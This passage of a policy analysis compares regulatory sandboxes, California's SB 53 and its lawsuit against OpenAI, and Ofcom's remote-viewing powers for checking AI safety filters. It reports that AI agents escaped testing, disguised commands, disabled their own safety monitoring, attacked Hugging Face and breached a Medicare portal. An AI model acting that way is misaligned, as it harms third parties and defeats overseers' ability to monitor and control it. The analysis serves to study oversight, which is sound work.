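At the end of a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. The company can show this report to other authorities, which must take it "positively into account" when they assess whether a system complies with the Act. The report does not certify compliance, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation* noted of the draft rules. The public sees it only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read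 a national authority's report. National authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, including incidents, but these could omit the recall of any individual filter.

A company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith pays no administrative fines for breaking the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped to supervise the test. It doesn't cover damages, so if a filter missed a suicidal user during the test, the user's family could still sue.

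### The deadline and the number of sandboxes

Every EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or a shared one, in operation by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The AI Office must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, but it is unclear how many currently operate, though the number is probably small. Citing Politico, 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that in November 2026 six member states had not chosen an authority to supervise the AI Act and ten had made only preliminary decisions. Spain started early, and its sandbox led to official guidelines in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary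 Research Service (2026). In September 2026, the Czech Republic was still asking firms what they wanted from a sandbox.

The Czech questionnaire also distinguishes a sandbox, where a firm and an authority work through regulatory questions, from a technical testbed, where engineers measure accuracy, bias or security (Computertrends' *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku* describes both). In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise presents sandbox work as the examination of "new and complex legal questions". A company might therefore leave a sandbox with a good answer on how the Act classifies its chatbot but no figure for its filter's recall. The law permits such measurements, but someone has to include them in the sandbox plan.

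### The FCA's AI Live Testing

AI Live Testing is for financial firms that are nearly ready to launch an AI system. The first group started in October 2025 and the second in April 2026. The FCA (2026) named seven participants in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and eight in the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both, so the scheme has 14 participants. Their projects include investment support, credit-score advice, payments by AI agents and money-laundering detection.

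Each project has three phases, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*. The firm first explains its system, who is responsible for it and the main risks. The FCA and its technical partner, the British company Advai, then assess whether the firm's planned tests, guardrails and monitoring address those risks. Finally, the firm runs the system with customers, usually over about six months, and the two sides evaluate the findings together.

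For this purpose, the FCA's definition of an AI system includes controls on inputs and outputs and the role of human reviewers, so it covers most of a live safety system. But the firm does the testing and monitoring itself. The terms state only that the FCA "may ask for firms to share monitoring information", and they exclude auditing and technical certification. The FCA therefore learns a lot about how a firm plans to monitor its system, but what it learns about the system's actual behaviour depends on what it asks for and what the firm recorded.

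Testing is due to finish by the end of 2026. The FCA had planned to publish its evaluation of the scheme by then, but has postponed publication to the first quarter of 2027. It has already published some lessons in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on AI Live Testing, ordinary supervision and other work with industry. The report contains 20 short case studies, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes as illustrative and creating no new requirements.

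The FCA counted as good practice one firm's live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to pass customers to human advisers, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It also warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerable people without proper testing, and against treating human review as a cure for a weak system, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, and staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

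A bank that reads about the list of vulnerability signals can copy the idea but doesn't learn how many vulnerable customers the list missed.

### The self-harm filter in each scheme

The FCA accepts only projects relevant to financial services, so the company with the self-harm filter could not bring it a general chatbot. A bank could bring a similar filter if its chatbot talks to customers about their debts and needs to recognise those in despair.

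| | Article 57 sandbox | AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The authority sees what the plan requires; the plan could fix the threshold at 0.8 | The FCA and Advai can discuss the threshold when they assess the bank's controls |
| Logs | The company hands over what the plan requires | The bank keeps the logs, and the FCA may ask for them |
| Misses | Visible only if the plan includes a search for them | Visible only if the bank's own tests include a search for them |
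| What ends | The agreed plan, the supervised test and the protection from fines for what the company does next | Help from the FCA and Advai, and the joint evaluation |
| What continues | The authorities' ordinary powers; the company's liability for damage | The FCA's ordinary supervision of the bank |

Finding the cases a filter misses takes a lot of reading. Suppose 100,000 conversations pass through the filter during the trial and it flags 500, of which 90 show a real risk. Reviewers also read all 2,000 conversations that scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and find 20 more. The filter has caught 90 of 110 known cases, a recall of 82 per cent.

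That leaves 97,500 conversations with scores below 0.5. If the reviewers read a random 3,000 of these and find no real cases, there could still be as many as 95, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, and recall could be as low as 44 per cent. If they read 30,000 and find none, no more than about eight are likely to remain, and recall is at least 76 per cent.

A sandbox is a good place to review chats that the safety system didn't flag, because the supervisor can settle the method before the trial starts. The plan can require the company to keep unflagged chats that it would normally delete, and to ask trial users for permission to let reviewers read them. Investigators who arrive after an incident can do neither. However, users who know that a stranger may read their messages might write less candidly.

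### What happens after the trial

The trial also differs from the product in scale. In the trial, the filter flagged 0.5 per cent of conversations. If the chatbot later handles ten million conversations a day, the same threshold would produce 50,000 flags a day, and the company would be under pressure to raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. If it did, the exit report would still describe a filter set at 0.8. Article 57 does not require the company to tell the sandbox authority about changes it makes after leaving.

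The FCA's terms require a firm to discuss material changes in its use of AI with the regulator, but only during the project. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), firms responding before the scheme began pointed out that a model's behaviour in use can differ greatly from its behaviour in earlier tests, and that suppliers continuously update large models without their customers being able to see the changes. A bank could leave its filter unchanged and still get different results because the supplier had altered the underlying model.

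The FCA already supervises the bank, so it can at least return to it later. A company that leaves an Article 57 sandbox also remains subject to the authorities' normal powers, but the authorities would have to decide to use them.

### Who volunteers, and with what

A firm with a poor filter can choose not to apply. Among those that do apply, the FCA's admission criteria favour well-prepared firms, since applicants must already have identified their system's risks, done some testing and shown that they can govern it. This makes sense when customers' money is at stake, but it means the FCA sees relatively little of the firms that would worry it most. Fourteen firms are in live testing, while a joint survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, reported by The Paypers, found that 86 per cent of financial firms now use AI.

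Firms that volunteer also choose which systems to submit. The chatbot company could submit its new self-harm filter, which it has spent a year on, and leave out an old system for spotting banned users who return. An authority can refuse an application, but neither scheme lets it demand a different system.

An Article 57 sandbox offers a chatbot company fairly modest benefits. Ahern identifies the obvious audience as providers of high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education and must pass a formal assessment before launch. A general chatbot usually falls outside that group, so its provider gains little from an exit report that speeds up the assessment. Protection from fines is valuable mainly to a firm that thinks it might otherwise be fined. Ahern also lists reasons why even high-risk providers might stay away, including worries about confidentiality,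 the sandbox's inability to relax the Act's rules, and the lack of any presumption afterwards that the system complies.

### Helping a firm and supervising it

Suppose the authority advised the company to set its threshold at 0.8, and after launch a teenager whose conversation scored 0.78 is badly hurt. To criticise the threshold, the authority would have to criticise its own advice. Its staff may also have spent months with the company's engineers and want the product to succeed. This can make an authority slower to find fault, even if nobody is corrupt.

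Ahern sees "an undeniable tension" between promoting innovation and reducing risk in financial sandboxes, and notes that the AI Act asks national authorities to be guide, supervisor and enforcer at once. The FCA's scheme has similarly mixed aims, since its admission criteria include a project's potential to contribute to British economic growth. The law firm Freshfields described AI Live Testing as part of the FCA's move from mainly setting rules to working directly with firms on practical solutions.

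Article 57 offers some protection against this, since the authority keeps its power to stop a test and a company that ignores the plan loses its immunity from fines. The Czech questionnaire states that a regulator in a sandbox must keep its institutional role, unlike a lawyer, who works only for the client. A regulator could go further and have staff who did not advise on a system investigate it.

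Firms also want separation, but for a different reason. Respondents told the FCA that live testing should be separate from its supervisory work, presumably so that they could speak frankly. But if a bank told the testing team that its filter missed a third of customers in distress, the supervisors would need to know, and complete separation would keep that information from them. A reasonable compromise would be to let the testing team keep ordinary mistakes to itself but require it to pass on any risk of serious harm that the firm doesn't promptly fix.

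### What regulators have learned

The best argument for sandboxes is that they teach regulators things they would struggle to learn from documents. Ed Towers, who runs the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, has said that live testing gives the regulator important information about risks in practice (Towers, 2026). The October report and Spain's guidelines are evidence that some of this learning reaches other firms. An official who has watched a bank's staff argue over when its chatbot should bring in a human will also probably send the next bank a better request for information.

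Early testing can also reduce harm directly. A flaw that affects a few thousand trial users is easier to repair than one that affects millions, and a firm that hasn't launched yet has less reason to defend its design. Ahern accepts that small-scale trials lower the risk to consumers and let firms make changes as they go.

How often this happens is much less certain. Ahern notes a shortage of empirical research on whether sandboxes work. The better-supported findings link new financial sandboxes to more venture investment, but they provide little evidence about safety. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time for the few firms they help. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed a recommendation on sandboxes of all kinds that encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate them, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*.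 For AI safeguards, a convincing evaluation would compare the number of serious faults found in the sandbox with the number that appeared after launch. The FCA could publish such figures in its report in early 2027.

### Frontier developers

No frontier developer appears to have put its main model's safeguards into an Article 57 sandbox, and none is among the FCA's participants. A developer could join AI Live Testing if its models were important to financial services, but the FCA would examine a particular financial use, not the filters on the developer's public chatbot.

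Banks that buy the developers' models may still bring them into testing indirectly, inside their own products. The FCA's respondents complained that suppliers sometimes can't or won't explain their algorithms, known biases or margins of error. A bank with such a supplier can show the FCA its own filter and the messages that reached that filter, but not what the supplier's filters blocked or let through earlier.

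Frontier developers already get expert testing from UK AISI and US CAISI with little risk of a fine, so a sandbox offers them less than it offers a start-up. According to The Paypers, the FCA plans to work with frontier labs on rules for AI agents that handle money, which could bring the labs closer to the FCA's testing. The AI Office's sandbox would be a more natural place to test a chatbot's self-harm filter, if a developer chose to bring one.

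## California's reporting law and its suit against OpenAI

Joining a sandbox is voluntary, but frontier developers must comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has required them to publish or file several documents about catastrophic risk, and it was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Even with these requirements in place, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says he still doesn't know the full extent of the problem after opening an investigation, sending a subpoena and suing OpenAI.

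### What developers must publish or file

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out four kinds of document.

| Document | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
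| Safety framework: how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and responds to incidents | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially changed model, including summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | By the time of release | The public |
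| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

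Developers decide most of what goes into these documents. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must follow its own framework, so it can break the law by promising to monitor its agents continuously and then failing to do so, and it can reduce that risk by promising less.

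The incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use. A developer could write "an agent evaded monitoring for two days" and attach no logs. An official couldn't tell from that whether the monitor missed the agent or raised an alert that nobody read.

### Which incidents count

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control. The law doesn't cover a chatbot filter's failure to detect that a teenager is suicidal.

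Three of the four types of critical safety incident require actual harm. Tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The third type is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

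The Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone or caused anything like $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if it fit the fourth type. Some of the agents disguised their commands, but OpenAI could argue that these small experiments didn't materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but the information in it will be anonymous and aggregated.

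### Penalties, whistleblowers and inspection

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. According to the committee's analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to address opponents' concerns. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. Canada's Bill C-34 would allow penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue.

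The whistleblower rules are stronger. They protect employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. If one of them sues over a dismissal and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

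These protections don't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill. Employees in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 gives no official a right to inspect a live safety system. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the law doesn't authorise it to enter a developer's premises, demand logs or test a monitor. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

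Legislators had a political reason to keep SB 53 narrow. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a narrow law that he would sign was arguably better than a second veto. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even the narrowed version.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

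### What OpenAI has published voluntarily

OpenAI has disclosed much that SB 53 probably doesn't require. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that the company had adopted a framework a month earlier for disclosing such incidents, under which it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

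Some disclosures concerned fairly ambiguous behaviour. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Of the incidents OpenAI has made public, these two look closest to SB 53's fourth type, though it isn't clear that they raised the risk of catastrophe enough to qualify.

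In mid-October, OpenAI published a case that had happened more than four months earlier, in early June. Reuters noted that AI firms have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

SB 53's 15-day deadline wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, even for incidents that qualify, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI has said it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report much later than one with good monitoring and still meet the deadline.

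In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It isn't clear when OpenAI discovered the breach, so the delay may have come from weak monitoring, slow notification or both.

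In either case, Australian officials lost about three months in which they could have looked for the flaw and checked what the agent had seen. SB 53 would probably not have helped them. The breach doesn't appear to have caused the kind of harm the law covers, and an incident report would have gone to an office in California, which may share it with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. The law doesn't require anyone to warn a foreign government.

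### The state's suit

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents more broadly (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

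The state argues that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments but didn't provide them. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, it alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. No court has ruled on these claims.

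The suit rests on two older and broader laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI's assurances about safety misled the public. The other is public nuisance law, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties.

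The complaint's title page cites these two laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reported an allegation that OpenAI hadn't carried out the monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. If that document is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the same failure could violate both SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law.

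Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to prove 50 injuries or $1 billion of damage. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so if the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately, as California courts have sometimes done in consumer cases. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than a $400,000 penalty.

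OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

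Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted. Days before the state sued, four advocacy groups brought their own Unfair Competition Law case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The problem is common to the industry, but that doesn't excuse OpenAI if the state can prove that the company made misleading promises about it.

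The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the investigators. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that detailed questions about the incidents had gone unanswered. Blog posts are a poor answer to a subpoena because Bonta's staff could already read them, but OpenAI may have intended to send more, and seven weeks isn't very long for a large company to search its records.

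### Eighty incidents and nineteen cases

The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It isn't clear whether OpenAI gave the number in response to the subpoena or in other discussions, but the state learned it while investigating the company, not from a public incident report.

The 80 losses of control during testing and the 19 cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI chose to publish are probably counts of different kinds of event, so the difference between them doesn't show that OpenAI hid 61 cases. The published cases could include ordinary internal work as well as tests. If both figures did cover the same kind of event, at least 61 of the 80 would have been unpublished in mid-October.

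The published cases and the total of 80 may also use different units. OpenAI might count the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents, as one loss of control, several, or hundreds. If the 19 published cases covered an average of four losses of control each, they would account for 76 of the 80, leaving four undisclosed.

Bonta's office has made the comparison harder by changing its wording. The complaint refers to losses of control, but the office's press statement described the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An agent that opens a forbidden website has escaped control but has not necessarily attacked anyone. International Business Times UK correctly noted that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

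Some gap probably remains. NPR reported that the figure was higher than both what OpenAI had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found independently. To measure the gap, the state would need OpenAI's list of the 80, with the date, number of agents and systems reached for each, and the definition OpenAI used to compile the list.

### What a court can order

The suit gives the state a way to get that list. During discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other, California's rules allow each side to demand documents, ask written questions and examine witnesses under oath. A party can also ask to inspect, test or sample electronic records. If the other side refuses, a judge can order it to comply and penalise further refusal, in serious cases by treating disputed facts as proved.

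Through the suit, California could obtain much more evidence than an incident report provides. A judge could order OpenAI to produce the internal messages behind its decision to let the hacking test continue in June, which its outside assessors can't read. An expert for the state could also ask to run OpenAI's early-July monitor on transcripts of the attack, to help check the company's claim about early warning.

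An incident report contains only the developer's account, but the state can also use discovery to obtain evidence from outside the company. Hugging Face has its own records of the attack, which the state could compare with the list OpenAI supplies.

However, the state would get this evidence late. It can generally demand documents ten days after it serves the complaint, and the company then has 30 days to respond. Even without delays, the first responses would arrive around the end of 2026, more than five months after the attack. OpenAI can also object that requests are too broad or would expose trade secrets, and each dispute may take weeks or months to resolve. OpenAI will probably have replaced the July monitor by the time an expert examines it.

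Some evidence may not last that long. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, but that duty doesn't restore records it has already deleted. The outside investigators who visited OpenAI in August already found gaps in many transcripts.

Discovery is also limited to the dispute before the court. California's case about escaped agents is unlikely to produce evidence on whether ChatGPT alerts parents about a child in danger, though other lawsuits might. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users, and Reuters counted more than 30 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The plaintiffs in those suits could ask for the reviewers' records from June 2025, which would show how OpenAI decided not to call the police. But courts often keep such material confidential, and a settlement could end a case before the public sees any of it.

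### Models used only inside the company

A regulator can't ask about a system without knowing that it exists. SB 53's public transparency reports cover models that a developer makes available to others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions that the public couldn't use, so the law didn't require a transparency report for those versions.

For internal models, the state depends on the confidential summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. These cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but SB 53 doesn't require a list of the models in use. If a developer runs five unreleased models and has assessed only three, its summary might describe those three accurately and leave the office with no reason to ask about the other two. A broad subpoena can reach the unassessed models by demanding records of incidents involving any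 model, but the attorney general needs some reason to send one.

Even a thin written record can make it riskier for a firm to mislead. If a developer states in an April summary that no agent has escaped a test, and discovery later produces an engineer's report of an escape in March, the attorney general would have a dated statement and a document contradicting it. SB 53 helps by requiring developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. California's present case depends on a similar comparison between what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring and what the state says was happening inside the company.

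The incentive is weaker than it looks because the law excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and a cautious lawyer can avoid false statements by approving only vague ones. A developer also pays the penalty only if someone discovers the deception. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, a $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $50,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, though the damage to its reputation could be much greater.

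Employees could considerably raise the state's chance of hearing about an unreleased model, because they know which models exist and what went wrong with them. California has accused OpenAI of discouraging its staff from speaking up about safety, NPR reported. If the accusation is true, the state may have lost its best chance of learning about such a model before one of the model's agents appeared on someone else's servers.

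## Ofcom's power to watch a service's systems run

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, can order an online service to run its systems while Ofcom's staff watch. SB 53 gives California's officials no right to see a developer's systems in operation, and a sandbox only covers firms that volunteer. Ofcom's power comes from the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which requires social media platforms, search engines and pornography sites to protect people from illegal content and children from harmful content. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation under the Act into X, after reports that people were using the platform's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

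### The powers in the Act

Ofcom gets most of its evidence through information notices. Under section 100(1), it can send one to a firm it regulates or to anyone else who appears to hold information it needs, and the notice can cover documents held abroad. Ofcom can also require the recipient to run a test to produce new information. Its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) describes how it expects to use this power and several stronger ones.

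| Power | Place in the Act | What Ofcom can require | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Section 100(1)–(2) | The firm runs a test to Ofcom's specification and sends the results | None fixed |
| Remote viewing | Section 100(3) | The firm shows Ofcom its systems, or a test of them, in real time | 7 days |
| Skilled person's report | Section 104 | An expert examines matters that Ofcom specifies; the firm must help and pay | Ofcom usually contacts the firm first |
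| Entry without a warrant | Schedule 12, paragraph 2 | Ofcom inspects premises, documents and equipment, and can watch a test there | 7 days |
| Audit | Schedule 12, paragraph 4 | The firm opens its premises, shows how its systems work and explains its documents | 28 days |
| Entry with a warrant | Schedule 12, paragraphs 5–7 | Ofcom searches premises and can seize documents and equipment | None |

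Audits and inspections without a warrant let Ofcom watch a system only on equipment at premises in the UK. Remote viewing works even for a firm with no UK office, and Ofcom expects it will often be the only way to see such a firm's system run.

A skilled person does similar work to the outside assessors at OpenAI, but on different terms. Ofcom sets the questions and either appoints the skilled person or approves the firm's choice, after checking for conflicts of interest. The firm's current and former staff must give the skilled person any help reasonably needed, whereas OpenAI's assessors had to negotiate for interviews.

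The Act also limits these powers. An information notice must be proportionate to the use Ofcom will make of the information. Firms don't have to hand over legally privileged material, but they can't refuse an information notice because the material is confidential. Ofcom plans to reserve remote viewing, skilled persons' reports, audits and inspections for more serious or complex cases.

Under section 109, a firm commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly answers a notice with materially false information, encrypts its answer to stop Ofcom understanding it, or deliberately suppresses, destroys or alters what Ofcom asked for. These offences can lead to imprisonment, but failing to comply with a notice carries only a fine. Ofcom can require the firm to name a senior manager responsible for the response, and section 110 makes that manager criminally liable for failing to take all reasonable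 steps to prevent the firm's offence. Section 111 and Schedule 12 create similar offences for audits and inspections.

Ofcom can instead fine a firm up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a firm with qualifying revenue of £1 billion, the maximum would be £100 million. Once Ofcom has fined a firm for giving false information, nobody can prosecute the firm for the same act.

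### One remote viewing

If Ofcom wanted to check the filter meant to stop Grok undressing people in photographs on X, it would normally send X a draft notice first so that the two sides could settle the technical details. In the final notice, Ofcom would state what it wanted to see, why, when and in what form, and would set out the test. The test might consist of 1,000 requests for Grok to edit a photograph, 500 to undress the person and 500 to make a harmless change, such as a different coat.

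Ofcom could write the requests itself and send them in a password-protected file. If it gave X the password only when the session began, X's engineers couldn't adjust the filter to those requests beforehand. Ofcom would probably have to use photographs of consenting adults or invented faces, because since February 2026 it has been illegal in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

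On the day, X's employees would run the test and share their screen over a video call. Ofcom's officials could see each result and ask questions, but they couldn't type a request or change a setting. Afterwards X would send the results in writing, usually as totals. If the filter blocked 475 of the 500 forbidden requests, its recall on this test would be 95 per cent, and if it blocked 10 of the harmless ones, its false positive rate would be 2 per cent.

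X would still control the computer, the software on it and everything outside the shared window. Ofcom expects to use a separate test environment wherever a firm has one, and to test on the live servers only in exceptional cases. X's test copy might block any request that scored above 0.7, while the public version of Grok blocked only those above 0.9. The 95 per cent would then be an accurate result for the test copy's filter, which the public does not use.

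Ofcom could deal with this by having X's staff open the live settings during the same call and confirm the filter version and threshold in writing. X would commit an offence if it knowingly gave the wrong threshold, but it could probably leave the difference unmentioned without breaking the law if Ofcom never asked. A lot therefore depends on how well Ofcom's staff write the notice.

Section 100(3) also covers the ordinary operation of a firm's "systems, processes or features", even when no test is being run. Ofcom could therefore ask to see information that a test copy lacks, such as the queue of reports waiting for X's moderators and how long the oldest report has been waiting.

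### Watching a system and querying it

In February and March 2026, Ofcom's researchers used their own accounts to examine X and the version of Grok on it. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* on its platform research links this work to the investigation. Ofcom can do this kind of research without a statutory notice or the firm's help. If Grok refuses a request, a researcher can immediately try a different wording. At a remote viewing, the researcher would have to ask an employee to try it, and the employee could object that the statutory notice didn't cover it.

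But a researcher with an ordinary account sees only what other users see. If no picture appears, either the model refused or the filter blocked it. If a picture does appear, the filter may have scored it just below the threshold or missed it completely. X's staff could show Ofcom which of these happened, so the two methods work best together.

A firm may also know that Ofcom is testing its service with ordinary accounts. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom publicly announced the tests of Grok on 17 February, so X could have taken more care than usual for the following six weeks. For later research on how platforms handle illegal content, Ofcom planned to use, where necessary, accounts that nobody could trace to it.

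Ofcom is now testing chatbots more widely. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) on AI chatbots describes research on ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie, using fictional users aged 13 to 17 and over 18. Researchers are looking at how people sign up, what answers the chatbots give and what safety controls they offer. Ofcom expects to finish by the end of 2026 and publish soon afterwards.

### Firms' objections

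Firms could object when Ofcom consulted on its guidance in 2024. Their comments and Ofcom's replies are in *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* (2025), a statement Ofcom published with the final guidance.

Google wanted Ofcom to rule out tests on live users and their data, and warned that open-ended tests could amount to surveillance. Ofcom replied that it doesn't expect to require continuous tests, will normally ask for totals and will limit the personal data it sees. It kept the option of testing on the live service but changed its guidance to make test environments the normal choice. This protects users but makes mismatched settings more likely.

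Google's main security worry was that criminals could use what Ofcom saw to get round its systems. The trade association techUK feared that remote viewing might disrupt a site. Ofcom answered that its staff can't control the service or make a firm weaken its encryption, and that disclosing what they learn without authorisation is a crime. It also said it would normally need only screen sharing. This answers techUK fairly well, because screen sharing gives Ofcom no way into the system, but an official who had seen a threshold could still leak it.

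The third complaint was about time and expense. Google said it would need more than seven days to build a test dataset from its own service. Ofcom agreed that some firms would need longer and said seven days is only the legal minimum. It also argued that remote viewing might save work, because its staff can answer the firm's questions about a test during the call. Some firms wanted a price cap on skilled persons' reports, but the Act doesn't allow Ofcom to set one.

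Other respondents thought Ofcom was being too cautious. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, worried that audits would come only after a system had done serious harm. It also proposed "remote execution", in which an examiner runs code on the firm's own systems and receives only the results, but Ofcom stayed with screen sharing.

The Children's Commissioner's Office, which represents children's interests in England, doubted that remote viewing would produce good evidence. It called the likely results "two-dimensional and time-limited" and wanted an independent official to watch alongside Ofcom. Ofcom thought this unnecessary because giving false information is already an offence. That deals well with the risk of a faked test, but it doesn't help if a firm tests the wrong version by mistake. A second official watching the same screen might not notice the mistake either.

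### The investigation of X

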